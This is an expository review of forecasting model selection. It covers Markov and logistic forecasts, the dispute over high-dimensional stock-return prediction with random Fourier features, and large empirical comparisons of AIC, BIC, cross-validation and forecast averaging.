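A sharper version of this objection applies to Werpachowska and Werpachowski's preference for Markov models over logistic regression. They reject the logistic forecast that nobody will use marijuana because that limit is "imposed by the mathematical structure of the method". But the structure of a Markov model also forces its forecast to level off, whatever the data, unless the chances of switching category are extreme. With two categories, a yearly chance a of starting and b of stopping, the gap between the current share and the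 steady state is multiplied by 1 − a − b every year. If a = 5% and b = 20%, only 6% of the gap is left after ten years.

The best reply is that the Markov form guarantees only that the share will level off, while the data determine the level, a/(a + b). Logistic regression fixes both, since with any nonzero slope the share must tend to 0 or 100%. This difference favours the Markov model for a series that has gone up and down for decades. The argument is much weaker for a series still rising, like obesity, because the data contain little information about where the rise will end.

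Werpachowska and Werpachowski treat the similar limits of their Markov variants as a sign of stability, but models that share a form will tend to share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence. The variants also don't always agree. Two Markov models for the American generation end at 63% and 80% obese, though Werpachowska and Werpachowski call their trends similar. They do add that such a steady state is what would happen if present behaviour never changed, which is a more modest claim than a forecast.

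### Combining stability with tested accuracy

*A cookbook for using model diagnostics in integrated stock assessments* lists four properties of a plausible model: its fitting procedure converges, it fits the data, its estimates stay consistent as data are removed, and it predicts observations that were not used to fit it. Stability seems best treated this way, as one requirement among several, with more weight given to prediction wherever the forecaster can test it.

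The test should use the horizon that matters. If each model needs at least five observations, the ten-year series allows only one five-year forecast. Fitted to years 1 to 5, the line forecasts 24.3 for year 10, the quadratic 14.2 and the cubic −12.4. The true value is 24, and repeating the last value gives 17. Divided by the error from repeating the last value, the models' errors are 0.04, 1.4 and 5.2, so only the line beats that simple forecast. One forecast is very thin evidence, and the line was lucky to come so close. The stability results add evidence here because they point the same way and do not depend on the value in a single year.

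Stability is most useful for choosing between models whose accuracy scores are too close to show which is better. Ding and colleagues note that a model chosen for prediction may have beaten close competitors by luck and still forecast almost as well as possible. That is true at the horizon tested, but two models that tie on one-year forecasts can be far apart after fifteen years. It then makes sense to prefer the one whose forecast revisions are no larger than its gains in accuracy.

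If several models survive, the forecaster need not pick one. In *Mortality Density Forecasts*, Cairns and colleagues found that central forecasts differed significantly even among the mortality models that met all their criteria. *Empirical validation of integrated stock assessment models to ensuring risk equivalence* (Kell, Mosqueira and colleagues, 2024) uses prediction skill to reject models and to weight those that remain. *Bayesian model averaging for mortality forecasting using leave-future-out validation* (2021) also bases its weights on forecasts of later data, and argues that combining models protects against relying on a wrong one. *Model confidence sets and forecast combination* (2018) found that discarding the worst mortality models and averaging the rest equally can improve accuracy. The average was not always the best forecast for men or for women, but it tended to be the best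 overall.

Averaging forecasts cancels errors only when some are too high and others too low. Seven of Butt and Haberman's eight models underestimated life expectancy when forecasting from 1982, so an equally weighted average of the eight would probably have done so too, however stable it was.

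## Forecasting stock returns with 12,000 parameters and 12 months of data

A dispute about US stock returns shows that the results of time-series cross-validation, the natural test for an overparameterised forecasting model, can be hard to interpret. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* that models with more parameters than observations predict the market better than simple ones. In their most extreme test, they fit 12,000 parameters to 12 months of data. An earlier version of the paper (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2022) describes the design in detail.

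### From 15 predictors to 12,000

The target is next month's return on the US stock market. The data run from 1926 to 2020, and the 15 predictors include inflation, interest rates, the ratio of dividends to prices and the previous month's return.

Malamud and colleagues turn these 15 numbers into thousands with random Fourier features. For each pair of features, they draw 15 random weights, multiply each predictor by its weight, add the results and double the sum. The two features are the sine and cosine of that number. For example, with only two predictors, worth 0.5 and −1, and weights of 1.2 and 0.3, the sum is 0.3, which doubles to 0.6, so the features are 0.56 and 0.83. Repeating this with 6,000 sets of weights gives 12,000 features. They contain no new information, but a regression on them can follow almost any smooth curve in the original predictors.

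Ridge regression then estimates one coefficient per feature from the latest 12 months and forecasts the next month's return. The window moves forward one month at a time, producing 1,080 forecasts. Malamud and colleagues repeated the procedure with 1,000 draws of the random weights and averaged the performance statistics.

### Scoring a forecast by trading on it

Their main measure is the profit from a market-timing strategy that holds shares in proportion to the forecast. Its return each month is the forecast multiplied by the market's return. The Sharpe ratio, given here on an annual scale, is the strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns.

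This measure can differ sharply from accuracy. Suppose the market returns 5% and then −3%, and the forecasts were 1% and 0.5%. The squared errors add up to about 28, compared with 34 for a forecast of zero. Multiplying both forecasts by 20 raises the total to 394, but it also multiplies every profit and loss by 20, so the Sharpe ratio stays the same. A model whose forecasts are far too large can still be useful for deciding when to hold more shares.

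A forecast that never changes earns the market's Sharpe ratio without any skill, so Malamud and colleagues also report an information ratio. It applies the same calculation to the part of the strategy's return that the market's return does not explain. The R² in the table is the proportional reduction in squared error relative to a benchmark, and it is negative when the model does worse than the benchmark.

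| Strategy (12-month windows) | R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio | Worst month, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | | 0.50 | | −4.5 |
| 15 predictors, minimum-norm fit | −9,764% | −0.11 | | −98.5 |
| 15 predictors, penalty 10 | −10% | 0.29 | | −4.7 |
| 15 predictors, penalty 1,000 | −4% | 0.46 | 0.33 | −2.4 |
| 12,000 features, penalty 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.31 | −1.2 |

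The model in the second row performs very badly because, with 15 parameters and 12 observations, it is close to the peak of the double-descent curve. With almost no penalty, the strategy's average return rises until p reaches about 12 and then stays flat, as the theory in the paper predicts. The Sharpe ratio keeps rising as p increases further because the forecasts become less volatile.

The 12,000-feature strategy did not beat simply holding the market on the Sharpe ratio. Its value lay in combination. An investor who had mixed the two in the best proportions, known only in hindsight, would have reached about 0.59. But the heavily penalised regression on the original 15 predictors did about as well on both ratios, so most of the gain in the table came from the penalty. The larger model's advantages were its milder worst month and an information ratio of 0.26 measured against the smaller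 model, with a t-statistic of 2.5. (A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 is the usual threshold for significance.)

Kelly and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that no forecaster has all the true predictors in the right form, so adding features improves the approximation, while shrinkage contains the extra variance. If the model were correctly specified, a true model with fewer parameters would be easier to estimate. In his slides *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) bases a rule for choosing p on this argument: "Use the largest P you can compute".

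### A weighted average of the last 12 returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, asks how 12 monthly returns could teach a model anything about predictors that take years to change. His answer starts from the algebra of the minimum-norm fit. When p exceeds n, the forecast is a weighted sum of the n training returns, with weights

$$w = K^{-1}k.$$

Here k lists how similar the current month's predictors are to those of each training month, and K is the 12 × 12 table of similarities among the training months. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity of two months is very nearly exp(−2d²), where d² is the sum of squared differences between their original predictors. The similarity is 0.82 when d² is 0.1, 0.37 when d² is 0.5 and 0.02 when d² is 2.

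Ordinary regression forecasts are also weighted sums of past outcomes, so that form is not a flaw in itself. With decades of data, the formula would pick out past periods that resembled the present and average what happened next. In a 12-month window, however, the most similar month is nearly always the latest one. If similarity halves with each month of distance, the formula gives the latest return a weight of 0.5 and all the others zero. Nagel finds that the weights decline more gradually with age in the real data. The strategy would therefore follow momentum, buying after recent gains, whether or not momentum had been profitable.

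Volatility also affects the strategy's holdings. When the predictors move a lot, all the training months look dissimilar to the current one, so the weights shrink and the strategy holds fewer shares. Malamud and colleagues were struck that the strategy sold nearly all its shares before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period, and thought the model had learned to do this. Nagel attributes the selling to the volatility of the predictors.

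He then built a strategy that uses no regression. It weights the last 12 returns by 12/78, 11/78, down to 1/78, and divides the total by the average variance of the predictors over the window. Its information ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for his replication of the 12,000-feature model. When he controlled for this strategy as well as the market, the larger model's unexplained return fell by about two thirds and its t-statistic fell from 2.4 to 0.9.

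To test whether the model could learn a different pattern, Nagel added artificial noise to the returns so that gains tended to reverse. The 12,000-feature strategy kept buying after gains, and its information ratio fell to −0.19. The t-statistic was only −1.8, so the loss is borderline significant, but there was no sign that the model had adapted.

### The intercept and the average of many draws

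Malamud and colleagues left the intercept out of their regressions. They also computed a Sharpe ratio for each of 1,000 random draws and averaged the ratios. Berk objected in 2023 that no investor can earn an average of 1,000 Sharpe ratios. Buncic (2025) included an intercept, averaged the forecasts across draws and then computed one Sharpe ratio. With both changes, simple models did best and performance no longer rose with p.

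The intercept matters because it makes a heavily penalised model forecast the average return over the training window instead of zero. With a 12-month window, trading on that average is a momentum strategy.

Guo and colleagues found that the original model had no intercept but had partly reproduced one. The predictors barely move in a year, so many of the sine and cosine features are almost constant within a window, and a constant feature with a coefficient acts as an intercept. Subtracting each feature's window average, still without adding an intercept, removed this effect. At a penalty of 1,000, the Sharpe ratio for 1931–2020 fell from 0.46 to 0.12.

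They then ran the model with a proper intercept. The last column reports a test of whether a strategy earns anything beyond what the market and the 12-month average explain.

| Strategy, 1931–2020 | Sharpe ratio | t-statistic, allowing for the market | t-statistic, allowing for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the market | 0.51 | | |
| 12-month average return | 0.43 | 2.70 | |
| 12,000 features, minimum-norm fit | 0.45 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
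| 12,000 features, penalty 1,000 | 0.45 | 2.91 | 1.16 |
| 12,000 features, penalty chosen by validation | 0.43 | 2.82 | 0.69 |

Every version looks skilful when judged only against the market, but none does when judged against the 12-month average. The minimum-norm fit and the version tuned by validation also had squared errors about 1% larger than those of the 12-month average.

### Penalties chosen on a single month

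Because a forecaster in 1950 could not have known that a penalty of 1,000 would work well over the next 70 years, Guo and colleagues chose the penalty separately at each forecast origin, fitting the model to 11 months and testing it on the twelfth. This rolling validation selected the largest available penalty in 47.68% of months. The median effective degrees of freedom were 2.49, including 1 for the intercept, compared with 12 for an exact fit.

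Guo and colleagues read this as the data pushing the model towards the historical average. But each choice rested on one validation month, which weakens the evidence. Suppose monthly market returns have a true mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 5%. One candidate forecasts exactly 0.5% and another forecasts 1.5%. The correct forecast has the smaller error whenever the return is below 1%, which happens only 54% of the time.

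A figure near 48% is roughly what coin tossing would produce. As the penalty rises, the forecast moves from the minimum-norm value towards the average, and the actual return usually lies well above both or well below both. Validation on one month then selects whichever end of the range is nearer the return, so each end should win about half the time. If nearly half the choices have 1 effective degree of freedom, we can learn little about the other half from a median of 2.5. Windows of 60 and 120 months still left one month for validation. The largest penalty then won 44% and 42% of the time, while the median effective degrees of freedom rose to 20.9 and 40.8.

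Guo and colleagues apply a cross-validation theorem that holds for large samples, so it doesn't guarantee anything about validation on a single omitted month. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the validation step, though, because no fixed penalty they tried with 12-month windows gave a significant gain over the 12-month average.

### Kelly and Malamud's reply

Kelly and Malamud (2025) say in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the criticisms have "little bearing" on the original theory or evidence. 양 (2025) sets out their answers to each critic in *Virtue of Complexity*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University.

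Kelly and Malamud left out the intercept on purpose, to stop the model from picking up the well-known momentum effect. When they add one, the forecasts do correlate strongly with momentum. Guo and colleagues' figures give some support to this reasoning. At a penalty of 1,000, the strategy's returns have a correlation of 0.97 with those of the 12-month average when the model has an intercept, and 0.50 when it doesn't. Without the intercept, the return that the 12-month average doesn't explain has a t-statistic of 1.81, just short of significance. Kelly and Malamud also defend the omission on the grounds that the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.7%. That is less convincing, because the regressions use returns divided by their recent volatility, and Guo and colleagues put the average of those at 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5.

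They reply that Buncic's average of many small models is itself a large model. If each of 1,000 draws has 12 features, the averaged forecast depends on 12,000. This seems right, and it makes part of Buncic's result evidence for a different kind of complexity. They add that the simple models' information ratios are much lower, even where their Sharpe ratios are higher.

Cartea, Jin and Shi (2025) argued that measurement error in the predictors makes added complexity harmful. Kelly and Malamud reply that this result is a special case of their theory, that enough artificial noise will ruin any model, and that the real data show the opposite pattern.

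They make three points against Nagel. First, they say his simple strategy is a distillation, meaning a small model built to copy the output of a large one, and nobody had proposed it before the large model existed, so he cannot use it to show that the large model was unnecessary. Second, they say a model should be expected to fail when someone replaces the returns with artificial ones and leaves the predictors alone, since the predictors have no reason to explain the new series. Third, they ran their own test with simulated predictors that had the persistence and correlations of the real ones but no link to returns, and the forecasting power disappeared.

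They also have evidence from other data sets. Kelly reports the same rise with p in international shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and interest rates. Several of those tests used past returns as predictors, so a mechanical momentum effect might explain their results too. Separate research compares thousands of individual US shares from 1963 to 2021, using 130 characteristics of each company, and also finds that larger models do better.

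Poor accuracy does not prove that returns are unpredictable, either. Bryzgalova (2026), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, explains a bound that Chen, Kelly and Malamud derived. If a model's R² on new data is R² and L is the loss they expect from its overfitting, the best achievable R² is at least

$$\frac{R^2+L}{1+L}.$$

A model with an R² of −5% and an expected loss of 10% would imply that at least 4.5% of the variation is predictable. This bound describes what a perfect forecaster could predict, and the 12,000-feature model may not have captured any of it.

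### What a placebo test has to preserve

A placebo test reruns a backtest after destroying the relationship that the model is supposed to exploit. If the model still performs well, something other than that relationship produced the performance. Researchers have so far run four such tests on this study, and the results disagree because the tests preserve different features of the data.

| Test | What changed | What stayed | Result |
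|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and Malamud | Simulated predictors with constant volatility | Persistence, correlations, returns | Forecasting power disappeared |
| Nagel, random signs | Direction of each monthly shock to each predictor | Persistence, size of every shock, returns | Information ratio 0.23 instead of 0.26 |
| Nagel, reversals | Returns | Predictors | Information ratio −0.19 |
| Guo and colleagues | Predictors moved to random dates, with an intercept in the model | Persistence, returns | Sharpe ratio 0.43 in both cases |

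Nagel objects that Kelly and Malamud's simulated predictors have the same volatility in every month. His explanation of the strategy's performance depends on changing volatility, so their placebo removed that mechanism along with the information in the predictors. His own placebo keeps the size of each predictor's monthly shock but multiplies it by +1 or −1 at random. With these predictors, the strategy kept most of its performance, with a t-statistic of 2.2.

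Nagel acknowledges that randomizing the signs preserves the size of every shock, so if calm predictors do forecast good returns, the placebo still contains that signal. But the model would have had to learn this from 12 returns, and the reversal test suggests that it can't. Kelly and Malamud's objection to that test would explain a strategy that earned nothing on the artificial data. It doesn't explain why the strategy lost money by continuing to follow momentum, especially since last month's return is one of the 15 predictors.

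Guo and colleagues' placebo test is the simplest to copy. At each forecast origin, they replaced the block of predictors with a block of the same length from a random date, then fitted the model to the true returns. They did this 100 times. The real predictors' Sharpe ratio ranked at the 33rd percentile of the placebo results, and their R² was below all 100. Since the model had an intercept, this shows that its performance came from the 12-month average return. The test doesn't directly cover the original model, which had no intercept.

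### Longer windows, other periods and smaller models

If a model learns from its training data, more data should normally help. Nagel notes that in the market-timing study the 12-month window beat longer ones. In the comparison of individual shares, 360-month windows beat 12-month ones, and he accepts that those models probably learn something. Malamud and colleagues' results with 60-month windows fit this pattern, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 for the 12,000-feature model and 0.49 for the 15-predictor regression with a penalty of 10.

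The original theory also does not easily explain why the results are so strong. In its own example, where p is ten times n, the strategy achieves a Sharpe ratio of 0.05, about a seventh of the best possible. If that figure is monthly, the annual equivalent is about 0.17, well below the 0.4 or more in the backtest.

Nagel finds that almost all of the strategy's return beyond the market's came before the 1970s. Guo and colleagues' version, at a penalty of 1,000, had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55 up to 1974, compared with the market's 0.46, and 0.35 afterwards, compared with the market's 0.56.

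Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, split the record into 15-year periods, about as long as a typical investor holds shares. The strategy averaged 7% a month in 2005–2019, 0.5% in 1975–1989 and 4% over the whole sample. These are raw returns, which include the reward for holding the market, so they need not match Nagel's timing. The gap between periods may also be largely luck. If the full-sample Sharpe ratio is about 0.45, a 15-year average has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points a month. The two periods are therefore 2.8 standard errors apart, while the best and worst of six such periods would typically be about 2.5 standard errors apart by chance.

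Coqueret and Laguerre got steadier results by raising the bandwidth, the multiplier that was 2 in the original study, but average returns then fell towards zero. Nagel's formula suggests this happened because a larger multiplier makes every past month look dissimilar to the present, which shrinks all the weights.

They also derive how much a model's error grows when the true coefficients change after training. For uncorrelated predictors and p above n, the change increases the minimum-norm fit's error by n/p times the change's squared size. When p is 1,000 times n, a change adds almost no error, but only because the model had learned about a thousandth of the signal. The random Fourier features in the stock study are strongly correlated, so the share of the signal learned there will be different.

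Nagel still expects a model with many predictors and suitable shrinkage to beat one artificially limited to a handful, provided that the sample is large enough to learn from. He objects to estimating the model from only 12 months of data.

### Choosing the benchmark

Training and test data were properly separated throughout this dispute, but the conclusion depended on the comparison. The same forecasts look valuable compared with the market, redundant compared with a 12-month average, and unprofitable on artificial returns. Before running a backtest, a forecaster can work out what each candidate model would forecast if its predictors contained no information, and include that forecast in the comparison. For ridge regression with an intercept, it is the average return over the training window. For the minimum-norm fit on slow-moving predictors, it is close to a recency-weighted average.

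A trailing 12-month average can also be a weak benchmark. If returns were independent with a constant mean, its squared error would be about 8% above the unavoidable minimum, because estimating the mean from 12 months adds 1/12 of the variance. A 30-year average would add 0.3%. The 12-month average is the right comparison for measuring what the 12,000 features contributed, but someone who wants an accurate forecast of next month's return should include the longer average among the candidates.

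## Which methods chose the better forecasts in large comparisons

The dispute over stock returns concerns a single series. Other researchers have used several selection methods to choose models for many series, then scored the chosen models on later data. Nearly all of these comparisons use models with far fewer parameters than observations, so they are a better guide to ordinary forecasting than to forecasting with overparameterised models.

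### Small models on tens of thousands of series

The largest comparisons use exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past values and gives recent values the most weight. Some versions add a trend, a seasonal pattern or both. For monthly data, the versions have between 3 and 18 parameters, far fewer than the 202 observations in the median monthly series of the M4 forecasting competition.

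Spiliotis and colleagues (2023), in *On the disagreement of forecasting model selection criteria*, used nine criteria to choose among up to 15 exponential smoothing models on more than 90,000 series. The criteria included AIC, AICc, BIC, the error on the fitted data and the error on a final stretch held out from fitting. They often disagreed and favoured models of different complexity. Choosing by the error on the held-out stretch gave the best forecasts overall, but on some seasonal data choosing by the error on the fitted data did better.

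With 200 observations, even the 17 coefficients of the largest model produce an optimism of only 0.17σ², and leaving out a strong seasonal pattern can increase forecast error by far more. The unpenalised error therefore often ranks such models correctly, but it cannot rank models that fit the data exactly, because it is zero for all of them.

Spiliotis and colleagues found that avoiding the worst candidate models mattered more than finding the best one. Two criteria could often choose different models, and differ in how often they found the best, yet lead to about equally accurate forecasts.

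In *Wielding Occam's razor*, Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022) varied the list of candidate models and kept the same selection criterion, AICc. They selected models for 50,045 monthly series and forecast the next 18 months. Their second family of models was ARIMA, which predicts from past values and past forecast errors, usually after converting the series to month-to-month changes. An ARIMA model's order is the number of past values and past errors it uses. The errors in the table are relative to the average error, on the fitted data, of repeating the value from a year earlier.

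| Candidates | Number of models (seasonal data) | Scaled error | Seconds per series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, all versions | 19 | 1.046 | 1.3 |
| Without compound-growth trends | 15 | 0.947 | 0.8 |
| Reduced list | 8 | 0.942 | 0.4 |
| ARIMA, order up to 1 | 5 | 0.962 | 0.03 |
| ARIMA, order up to 4 | 70 | 0.931 | 4.3 |
| ARIMA, order up to 8 | 495 | 0.941 | 255 |

Removing four models with compound-growth trends from the candidates for AICc selection cut the average error by 9%. A trend that grows by a constant percentage has as many parameters as one that grows by a constant amount, and the two can fit the past almost equally well, so AICc provides little basis for choosing between them. But forecasts from the compound trend can explode after 18 months, and a few that did dominated the averages.

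The ARIMA results show a mild winner's curse. Increasing the number of candidates from 70 to 495 raised the error by about 1% and multiplied the running time by 60. Petropoulos and colleagues report that AIC and BIC led to very similar conclusions, so in this test the list of candidates mattered more than the choice of criterion.

A repeat of the exercise on daily sales of Walmart products used 28,298 series and 13 successive four-week tests. Six exponential smoothing models gave a scaled error of 0.713 and four gave 0.714. A combination of decision-tree models based on the winning entry in a competition on the same data gave 0.717.

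### What a wrong choice costs

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, tested ten versions of cross-validation and held-out testing on 3,111 series, most of them daily. Each method used the first 70% of a series to choose among 50 models, including neural networks, random forests and penalised regressions. The study then used the last 30% to find which model was best at forecasting one step ahead. It did not include AIC or BIC.

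Each method found the best model for only 7% to 10% of the series, compared with 2% for a random pick. But the median error of the chosen model was only 0.28% to 0.58% above that of the best model. A single test on the final part of the training data was the worst method, and ordinary K-fold cross-validation, at 0.32%, was close to the best method.

A small loss in accuracy can mean that the methods chose well or that the candidates were nearly equal. Nearly equal candidates probably explain much of this result, since many models will forecast tomorrow's value of a daily series about equally well. Every method also lost a lot of accuracy on some series, which the medians don't show.

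The loss was larger for shorter series, with a median of roughly 1.2% to 2.3% for the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 observations. For such series, the study suggests dropping the earliest and smallest training sets from time-series cross-validation, but its figures support this only weakly. With errors averaged in the usual way, the loss was 1.39% with or without those sets. Dropping them reduced the loss only when the researchers averaged the models' ranks instead, from 1.44% to 1.30%.

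Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, simulated 7,200 series of 24 to 200 observations from nine known processes. For three non-seasonal processes, they compared an ARIMA model selected by AICc with one that was given the true structure and only had to estimate its coefficients. With 24 observations, selecting the structure raised the error by 9.9% to 13.9%.

### AIC, BIC and cross-validation on economic data

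Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, compared model-selection criteria using 134 monthly US economic indicators from 1960 to 2017. They forecast industrial production, unemployment, inflation, housing starts and an interest-rate spread, from one month to two years ahead. The forecasts covered 456 months from 1980 onwards, and they reran each selection method every two years.

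The comparison of criteria used autoregressions, which predict the target from its own past values, and factor models, which compress the 134 indicators into a few series that capture most of their common movement and use those as predictors. The table gives the change in R² on later data, in percentage points, when another method replaces BIC. The last-quarter test scores models on the most recent 25% of the data available at each date.

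| Method | Both kinds | Factor model | Autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-fold | −0.04 | −0.31 | +0.24 |
| AIC | −0.51 | −0.65 | −0.37 |
| Last-quarter test | −1.35 | −1.44 | −1.26 |

Only the last-quarter test was significantly worse than BIC, in the two right-hand columns. It also chose larger models than BIC and changed its choice more often. This fits Inoue and Kilian's finding that testing on held-out data tends to keep unnecessary parameters.

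The results differed between good and bad times, which the averages don't show. In recessions, AIC and five-fold cross-validation each beat BIC by about 3 points for autoregressions. BIC generally chose the smallest models, and larger ones tended to do better in recessions.

#### Eleven lags or one

The criteria disagreed more sharply in a study of Canadian inflation. In *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve*, Agyekum (2026) fitted a vector autoregression to 172 monthly observations of inflation and unemployment, predicting each series from the past values of both. AIC selected 11 months of past values, or 22 lag terms in each equation. BIC and the Hannan-Quinn criterion, whose penalty of 2 ln(ln n) per parameter lies between those of AIC and BIC, both selected one month.

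These choices put bounds on how much the extra lags improved the fit. Going from one lag to 11 adds 40 coefficients, which raises the penalty by 80 under AIC and by about 130 under Hannan-Quinn. Twice the log-likelihood must have risen by an amount between those figures. Since 40 useless coefficients would raise it by only about 40 on average, the long lags probably captured a real pattern. One possible explanation is that inflation is defined as a change over 12 months, so each new figure depends partly on how prices changed a year earlier.

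Agyekum kept the 11-lag model and tested it from September 2020 on. The table gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points of inflation.

| Model | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.49 | 1.09 | 1.78 | 3.32 |
| Vector autoregression, 11 lags | 0.57 | 1.28 | 2.15 | 4.06 |
| Random forest | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.07 |

Agyekum links the poor results at long horizons to overfitting that compounds as the model feeds its forecasts back into itself. But the 11-lag model was already 17% worse than ARIMA at one month, and only 22% worse at twelve. Most of the deterioration at longer horizons occurred in both models, and the test period included a surge in inflation to 8%. The table does not include a one-lag model, so it cannot show how much AIC's choice worsened the forecasts.

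The random forest's result also needs checking, because its errors were smaller at twelve months than at one month, which is unusual for an economic forecast.

#### Short psychological series

Liu and Zhou (2024), in *Using cross‐validation methods to select time series models*, simulated the short series common in psychology. The candidate models were a person's average, an autoregression and a vector autoregression. Ten-fold and blocked cross-validation generally selected the most predictive model more accurately than AIC and BIC, and blocked cross-validation did best.

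The cross-validation scores were still biased and tended to make the simpler models look better than they were and the vector autoregression look worse, especially with few observations. Cross-validation on a short series is therefore likely to favour small models.

### Which comparisons have p near n

| Comparison | Largest candidates | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Spiliotis and colleagues, monthly series | 18 parameters | 202 (median) |
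| Petropoulos and colleagues, ARIMA | About 10 parameters | About 200 |
| Agyekum, 11 lags | 23 coefficients per equation | About 90 to 160 |
| Ebrahim and El-Kotory, seasonal exponential smoothing | 15 to 18 parameters | 24 to 200 |
| Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, all indicators | 134 coefficients per month of data used | 240 to almost 700 |

Only the last two rows include cases where p is close to or above n. A vector autoregression can have more coefficients than rows of data without being overparameterised. Someone who answers eight questions a day for 60 days provides 60 rows for a model with 72 coefficients, but each of the eight equations has only nine coefficients and its own 60 outcomes.

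Ebrahim and El-Kotory's simulation had almost as many parameters as its 24 monthly observations, and AICc failed because it was too strict. It never selected a seasonal model for one of the processes, even though that process was a seasonal exponential smoothing model. The selected models had 2.7 times the error of repeating last year's values.

The size of AICc's penalty probably explains this. The simplest seasonal version has 15 parameters and the simplest non-seasonal one has 3. At n = 24 their penalties are 90 and 7.2, so AICc selects the seasonal model only if its sum of squared errors is about 31 times smaller. Under AIC, 2.7 times smaller would be enough. AICc is a sensible protection against overfitting, but here it excluded the yearly cycle that a forecaster would expect in monthly sales or temperatures. Repeating last year's values includes that cycle without estimating any parameters.

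Goulet Coulombe and colleagues come closest to having more parameters than data in their regressions that keep every indicator. With two months of each indicator, such a regression has 268 predictors at the first forecast date, when only 240 months of data exist. A penalty on the coefficients keeps these models away from the double-descent peak. The researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation and did not try AIC or BIC for it. Across all the models tuned by cross-validation, five-fold was on average at least as good as the last-quarter test for almost every target and horizon.

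Unlike the marijuana surveys, none of these studies compares AIC, BIC and cross-validation on unpenalised models with more parameters than observations. Their finding that the choice of criterion matters little therefore does not carry over to such models. A short list of sensible candidates probably still helps, because a bad candidate can more easily look good when p is large.

### Averaging instead of choosing

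A forecaster who cannot tell which of two models is better can average their forecasts. If the errors of two unbiased forecasts have variances of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the average has an error variance of 1.11. Choosing one model gives a variance of 1 if the choice is right and 1.5 if it is wrong, so choosing beats averaging only if the method picks the better model more than 77% of the time. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is still 0.8, the average has a variance of 0.9, which is lower than any selection method can achieve.

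Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested this on 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition. They averaged the forecasts from automatic ARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing and Theta, a simple method that combines a straight-line trend with exponential smoothing. The table gives scaled errors over 18 months, first for models fitted to only the last 24 observations, then for models fitted to the full history.

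| Forecast | Last 24 observations | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 1.175 | 0.939 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.129 | 0.966 |
| Theta | 1.150 | 1.006 |
| Average of the three | 1.096 | 0.929 |

The average beat all three of its members at both lengths, and by more on the short histories, where selection is hardest. In the simulations, however, Theta failed badly on series whose seasonal pattern drifted, which made the average less accurate than ARIMA. The median of the three forecasts was slightly worse still. Averaging guarantees only that the absolute error is no larger than the average absolute error of the members.

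Weights learned from other series can improve on equal weights. In the same M4 test, FFORMA, which weights models according to features of the series, had an error 17% below the competition's simple benchmark, compared with 13% for the equal-weight average and 11% for ARIMA. *Model combinations through revised base-rates* (Petropoulos, Spiliotis and Panagiotelis, 2021) also considers how the candidate models tend to perform in general. If a model looks slightly better on one series but has rarely been the best on thousands of others, its weight should fall.

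Both approaches need a large collection of similar series. Someone with only 39 yearly surveys doesn't have one, and it is then hard to do better than an equally weighted average of forecasts from a few sensible models.

### Shrinking one large model

The other option is to keep every predictor and shrink the coefficients. The forecaster then chooses one penalty instead of choosing among an enormous number of subsets of predictors, so small changes in the data no longer add predictors to the model or drop them.

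Goulet Coulombe and colleagues compared the factor model with nine forms of shrinkage based on ridge regression, the lasso and a mixture of the two. None beat the factor model on average, and methods that dropped predictors entirely sometimes lowered R² by up to 20 points. The factor model was not always best. For inflation in recessions, for example, regressions on all the indicators gave the best short-range forecasts. The factor model probably did well because many of the indicators measure the same business cycle, and its few factors summarise that cycle before the model is fitted to the target.

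Across all targets, nonlinear methods raised R² by up to 23 points, far more than any change of selection criterion did. One of them, kernel ridge regression, works like the stock-return model with an unlimited number of random features. Using only past inflation, with five-fold cross-validation choosing the penalty, it gave the best inflation forecasts 3, 9 and 12 months ahead. The nonlinear methods had at least 240 months of data to learn from, while the stock-return models had only 12.

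Ebrahim and El-Kotory also tested TimesFM-3, a pretrained Google model. It has 330 million parameters, learned from more than a trillion data points (about 3,000 per parameter), and estimates none from the new series. Over 12 steps, its error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for every combination of process and series length. Automatic ARIMA's error reached 2.22 times that of the best method, on seasonal series with two years of data.

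The model had a scaled error of 0.607 on 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after its documented training data ended. The error was 0.540 for ARIMA and 0.556 for the average of the three classical methods. The differences were not statistically significant.

TimesFM-3 was less reliable over long horizons. In one simulation the series grew, levelled off near 200 and stayed there, but the model forecast a decline to 128 after 48 steps. Its error was more than three times that of ARIMA.
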